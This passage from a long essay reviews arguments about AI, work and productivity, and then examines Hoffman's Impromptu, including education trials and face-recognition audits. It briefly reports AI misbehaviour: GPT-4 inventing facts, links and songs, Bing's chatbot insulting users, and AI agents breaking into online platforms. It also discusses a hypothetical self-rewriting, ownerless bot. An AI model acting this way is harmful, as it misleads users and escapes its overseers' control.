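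Smith adds that Chinese and Bangladeshi garment workers used descendants of the same machines while their wages soared. This is evidence against blaming the loom itself, but Acemoglu and Johnson blame the conditions around it, and displaced workers can find other jobs in a fast-growing economy.

### Can anyone steer invention?

Acemoglu and Johnson would remove tax advantages for automation, pay for training, strengthen unions and break up the largest technology companies. They would also subsidise technologies that raise labour's share of the value a firm adds. They rule out a tax on automation for now, because officials cannot easily distinguish automation from other uses of software. Scott Morton (2024), in *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, calls the thesis radical and highlights how it applies to consumers. In her summary, digital platforms exploit people's data without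 fair payment, and whether society benefits from technology depends more on governance than on competition.

Smith found no case in the book of a government or union pushing inventors towards technology that helped workers. The American unions the book praises bargained for training in the 1960s, which prepared workers for machines that employers had already chosen. Gans finds a compelling case that companies do have a choice, because firms in countries with stronger labour institutions choose differently and still compete. The two reviewers partly address different questions, since Gans's evidence concerns how firms adopt and use technology, while Smith asks who directs invention. In their 2024 paper, Acemoglu and Johnson repeat that harsh factory conditions "were choices", but name no government or union that steered an invention.

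Governments have steered invention before, for example by subsidising solar panels until they became cheap. But officials could be sure that solar panels would burn no coal, while nobody knows in advance whether a new program will create more tasks than it removes. Some experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists grew. Smith prefers wage subsidies and industry-wide bargaining, which raise workers' share without requiring a forecast. A wage subsidy would also encourage firms to look for technology that makes hiring worthwhile, so it might achieve some of the steering that Acemoglu and Johnson want.

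Paul Seabright, an economist who reviewed the book for the TLS (2023), also doubts that anyone can predict these effects. He notes that almost every technology complements some people's skills and replaces others'. He cannot tell whom the authors are arguing against, since Bill Gates appears first as a techno-optimist and later as someone worried about evil superintelligence. His charge that they contradict themselves on AI is less convincing. They call its promise an illusion and then describe it as "the mother of all inappropriate technologies", but a technology can disappoint on productivity and still put people out of work, as so-so automation does.

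Daniel Sarewitz, in *Economists Being Economists* (Issues in Science and Technology), thinks "choice" is the wrong word for technological change on this scale. In his view, technological systems grow out of institutions, interests and beliefs that nobody controls, and firms adopt worker-friendly technology when scarce labour and organised workers force them to. He credits better wages to political fights such as the American car workers' strike of 2023. If he is right, the book's argument about bargaining power still holds, but societies cannot choose among technologies in the way it suggests.

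In October 2026 Acemoglu still held that AI's direction "is for democratic institutions to decide" and that societies can overcome the polarisation that stands in the way (posts collected in Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). His claim is about who should choose AI's direction, but Sarewitz doubts that anyone can choose it.

### A small estimate and its critics

Gans himself objects that AI's productivity gains will be large. He cites programmers who became up to 50% more productive with an AI coding assistant, and argues that firms will reorganise around AI only if the gain justifies the trouble. However, a firm counts every wage it avoids as a gain, so the warehouse owner would install her machine to save £100.

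In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated the effect of AI on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. He used a version of Hulten's theorem to calculate the gain as the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, and firms can profitably automate 23% of them within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu lowers this to less than 0.53% because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy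 to learn and have a clear measure of success.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as large:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of these profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

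None of their inputs is more than three times his, but the differences multiply. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also raises a more basic problem. The calculation counts only cost savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out faster research and the value of discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made. This omission looks more serious now than it did in 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve staff, write that AI already appears to speed up research, and cite the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

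By June 2026, Acemoglu had barely changed his estimate, putting the ten-year gain at roughly 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He said huge gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, and he thought current models still failed at too much real-world work. Models had improved enormously since he chose his inputs, so keeping nearly the same estimate requires a strong belief that firms will be slow to use them. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, share some of that belief, although they are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do. They consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline, which is far more than Acemoglu's estimate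 implies.

### Productivity and pay in 2026

American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to detect in such data. Aghion and Bunel's implies about 0.7 points, which would still be hard to separate from the business cycle. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) shows how much the cycle matters. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2% over the year on a measure that excludes gains from working people and machines harder.

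Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. The data so far are therefore compatible with Acemoglu's estimate, but also with a much larger gain that arrives late, as electricity's did.

The latest quarterly US figures bear on the productivity bandwagon. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% while labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%. These figures imply that hourly pay rose by about 2.9% before inflation, more slowly than output per hour, though a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

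### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates an August 2025 study of payroll data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure the gap was 15% a year earlier, though the 2025 version reported 13% using a different calculation. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

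The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. Acemoglu and Johnson's theory predicts this difference. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, warn that they have not shown AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

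Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay barely changed. A government that tracked only wages would therefore miss the change that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found. Most handloom weavers had the opposite experience, keeping their trade but losing their income.

Acemoglu's remedies depend a great deal on how quickly such a gap might spread. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation would not come in the next few years, which left time to regulate and to encourage "pro-worker AI" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). If developers did reach artificial general intelligence, he expected "goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs". *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models something close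 to that. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers' total income would fall unless the economy grew by more than a third. Acemoglu's small estimate implies that governments have time to act, but it also makes the problem look less urgent. If the estimate is badly wrong, they will need his remedies much sooner than he expects.

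## AI as an amplifier of people: the argument of Impromptu

Acemoglu and Johnson think that employers and governments largely decide whether AI replaces workers or supports them. Hoffman leaves more of that choice to individual users. In *Impromptu* he argues that GPT-4 is a weaker tool when people let it do all the work, and a far more powerful one when they treat it as a co-pilot and add their own judgement. He calls this amplification, and in an interview for Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023), he said that "amplification intelligence" described the technology better than "artificial intelligence" did.

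The claim is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hoffman expects AI mostly to extend what people can do, and he urges them to use it that way. If employers used AI mainly to cut staff, for example, that could disprove the forecast but not the advice, because Hoffman could always reply that those employers had chosen badly.

### Writing a book with GPT-4

Hoffman often gave GPT-4 a word limit or a style to imitate, and he chose which replies to print and shortened some of them. For a chapter of imaginary interviews, such as one between the economists Friedrich Hayek and Elinor Ostrom, GPT-4 typically wrote a dozen versions of each interview, and he used one.

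In one exchange, Hoffman asked GPT-4 for a personalised plan to promote Ben Casnocha, a venture capitalist with whom he had written two books. GPT-4 credited Casnocha with a third, *Bold*, and recommended speaking at conferences, starting a podcast and entering hackathons. Hoffman tells readers that Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler wrote *Bold*, and that none of the advice was personalised. He then asks how a young professional could use AI in her career, gets a list he considers sound, and concludes that AI can serve as an adviser who is always available. He writes that even a poor suggestion is better than a blank page.

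He caught the mistake because he knew Casnocha's books. The young professional might not know enough about her industry to catch a similar mistake, and the people who most need help are often the least able to check whether it is correct.

Hoffman missed some errors himself. For the journalism chapter, he asked GPT-4 how much data the world produces and told it not to make anything up. Its reply included the claim that one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) would be enough to stream Netflix for 86 million years. Hoffman writes that he checked the reply and it appears to be correct. But an hour of ordinary streaming takes roughly a gigabyte, so an exabyte would last about a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

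### Good enough knowledge

Hoffman opens his chapter on invented facts with complaints about an unreliable new source that turn out to be about Wikipedia in the 2000s. He borrows its founder Jimmy Wales's description of it as "good enough knowledge", and expects language models to improve in the same way as millions of users expose their faults. As early evidence, he cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-3 invented facts 41% of the time and a version trained with human feedback did so 17% of the time. He also finds flawed answers useful. When he asked GPT-4 for examples of AI-assisted journalism, it produced a mostly correct list within seconds, which he used to decide what to look up.

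The comparison with Wikipedia leaves out that its readers can see an article's sources and every change made to it, which Hoffman praises elsewhere in the book. GPT-4 gave Hoffman fake links when he asked for sources. He also told Fortune that he had sent out a personalised copy of *Impromptu* with a music list that included three nonexistent songs. He had not checked the list because he assumed the model would get it right.

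An imaginary song does little harm, but professionals can make the same assumption with more serious results. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

### Homo techne

Hoffman spreads his main argument over several chapters. It has five steps:

1. People are tool-makers by nature. Hoffman would rename our species *Homo techne*, because he thinks that using tools helped to make our ancestors intelligent.
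2. Tools from stone blades to smartphones have extended human abilities, and societies have written rules to limit the harm as they learned about it.
3. Language models extend abilities in the same way, in teaching, law, journalism and most other work with words.
4. Wide use reveals faults and lets ordinary people influence the technology, while a ban would preserve existing injustices.
5. So people should use language models widely and keep improving them, with some regulation, and should not halt their development.

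The first step adds little to the argument, because even if tools made us human, a particular new tool could still be bad for us. Hoffman accepts this, and he also rejects the common view that technology is neutral. He writes that a car gives priority to effortless and powerful movement, whatever else people do with it. By the same reasoning, a reader needs to know what language models make easy, which human prehistory cannot show.

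The second step holds for whole societies over long periods, but less so for the people who live through the change. When Cowen asked on Conversations with Tyler who would lose from AI, Hoffman said people who are uncurious and want to live in the past, and called them Luddites. Merchant's history suggests otherwise, because the Luddites understood the machines well and curiosity would not have protected a handloom weaver's wages.

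The fourth step relies on a company's ability to correct software quickly. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted users in early 2023, the company responded within days by limiting the length of conversations. A developer can make such corrections only to a model that runs on its own computers. Hoffman told Cowen that open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter, is less safe, and that he prefers open access with safeguards. That preference is consistent with the fourth step, but it means that people's new abilities depend on a company that can change or withdraw them.

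### When the tool acts alone

Hoffman advises readers to think of themselves as directors coaxing a performance out of an actor, rather than as carpenters who know what each blow of the hammer will do. This describes prompting well, but it doesn't quite fit the idea of AI as an amplifier, because a director with a brilliant cast can make a better film without becoming a better actor. As a model does more of the planning and execution, its user becomes more like a client who commissions the work.

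Cowen pressed Hoffman on bots that earn money and belong to nobody. Hoffman replied that people should go ahead with AI that amplifies them, but that autonomy was a line to "cross carefully". He expected an early law to require every AI to have a person who owns it and answers for it. Cowen objected that a bot's owner might be a bankrupt company or an untraceable person abroad. Hoffman agreed that such bots were technically possible. He said that if someone had released one that could rewrite itself unobserved, people should "go capture it or kill it today".

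His answer on liability has a similar gap. He would hold developers responsible for dangers covered by an agreed set of safety tests, such as helping someone build a bomb, and users for most of the rest. Developers would then have a reason to keep the tests narrow, so it would matter a great deal who wrote them.

Hoffman's case for rapid, wide use of AI is strongest for assistants that act only when asked. But by September 2026 AI agents had broken into online platforms, as the chapter on containment described. Companies now build assistants and agents from the same models, so it is hard to speed up the use of assistants while being careful with agents.

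At the end of *Impromptu*, Hoffman also worries about an apparently successful future, a world without poverty in which people let AI write their love letters, choose their homes and decide whether they should have children. He rejects it and says that people will have to demand more of themselves as the models require less effort from them. That is a lot to ask of individuals, because an employee who insists on writing her own first drafts may look slow beside colleagues who don't.

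### Whose abilities?

A company can amplify its workers and still need fewer of them. Hoffman told Fortune that a firm that made each customer service worker ten times as productive might keep only a tenth of them. He was less consistent about sales. In the book, he expects the profession to shrink, though he thinks the remaining salespeople will probably earn more. Two months later, he told Fortune that companies would not want fewer salespeople just because each one could do more.

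Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI* raises a different problem, because the people she writes about are often not users. As a graduate student at MIT, she found that face-detection software recognised her dark-skinned face only when she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the two researchers assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by gender and skin type.

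*Gender Shades* (2018) reported that the products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, which hid a very large difference between groups. None got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the error rate for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

These figures describe software that is long out of date. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software.

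This history supports Hoffman's view that public criticism improves technology. But better accuracy does not help everyone the software examines. Buolamwini also writes about Brooklyn tenants who opposed their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at their building's entrance. A more accurate system would have amplified the landlord's power to watch them, and they had not chosen to use it.

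Hoffman acknowledges that facial recognition and predictive policing have done harm, but says he does not want to dwell on it. He prefers to discuss AI that individuals can use for themselves. One example is software that helps public defenders search video evidence, made by JusticeText, a company in which he has invested. Public defenders have too little time for each case, so they could gain a great deal. But prosecutors can buy similar tools, and a defendant benefits only if the defence gains more than the prosecution does.

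### Does it help students learn?

The book's first full chapter is about education, its most hopeful example. Steven Mintz, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had his students write essays with ChatGPT and hand in a record of what they changed. Cherie Shields, a high-school English teacher, needed about a week to comment on 80 essays and found that ChatGPT could give each student feedback immediately. Both teachers were enthusiastic, but neither had measured what students learned. Hoffman concedes that several education companies ran controlled trials and found that their products made no difference. When he asked GPT-4 what would improve schools on a large scale, its answers became so confused that he turned to human experts.

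His best evidence predates language models. Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost schools in Kenya, gave teachers tablets with a script for every lesson. In a randomised trial, its pupils learned in two years what would have taken other pupils more than three. But the scripts left teachers little room for judgement, so the result is better evidence for standardised lessons than for amplifying teachers.

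In most jobs it may be enough for a person to do better work with the tool, but a student also needs to become more capable without it. Cowen asked whether people who rely on GPT would ever learn to write from scratch. Hoffman admitted that this was "probably a little harder", but thought they would get better at recognising good writing.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor. They gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took an exam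 without help.

| Practised with | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers and did not realise that they had learned less. The chatbot amplified their performance while they had it and left them worse at mathematics afterwards. The tutor avoided that harm, but the huge advantage it gave students during practice did not carry over to the exam either.

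Other trials have found gains. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The researchers had written the tutor's step-by-step solutions. They tested students straight after each lesson, so the trial did not measure how much students remembered months later.

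In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study by Martín De Simone and colleagues, secondary-school students in Nigeria used a GPT-4 chatbot after school for six weeks with guidance from teachers. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students outside the programme, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The other students got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

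In the trials where AI helped, teachers or researchers had decided in advance how students would use it. That fits Hoffman's advice to keep people in charge, but not his advice to "just try it", which is what the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot did.

### Reception and Superagency

*Impromptu* attracted few serious reviews. Michael Attard, in the South Korean local magazine Gwangju News, called Hoffman an "unabashed believer" in AI's power to improve the world and people. The Journal of Information Technology Case & Application Research published five pages on the book in December 2024, almost two years after it came out. Most of the attention came through interviews, and Cowen tested the argument harder than most interviewers did. The book's novelty probably helped it get noticed and then made it date quickly, since anyone could soon have similar conversations with GPT-4.

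Hoffman returned to the subject in *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato. By superagency they mean what happens when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time, so that each person benefits from everyone else's new abilities as well as their own. This idea improves on *Impromptu*, which is mostly about the individual user, because a patient can benefit from a doctor's AI without using it. But people are also affected by the new abilities of landlords, employers and fraudsters, and Hoffman and Beato's definition includes only the benefits.

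They divide opinion about AI into four camps. Doomers fear that it will destroy humanity, gloomers worry about nearer harms such as bias and lost jobs, zoomers want as few limits as possible, and bloomers, including Hoffman, are hopeful but want the public to take part in developing AI. Buolamwini's concerns would put her among the gloomers, although her tests of face-analysis software are a good example of the public participation that bloomers want.
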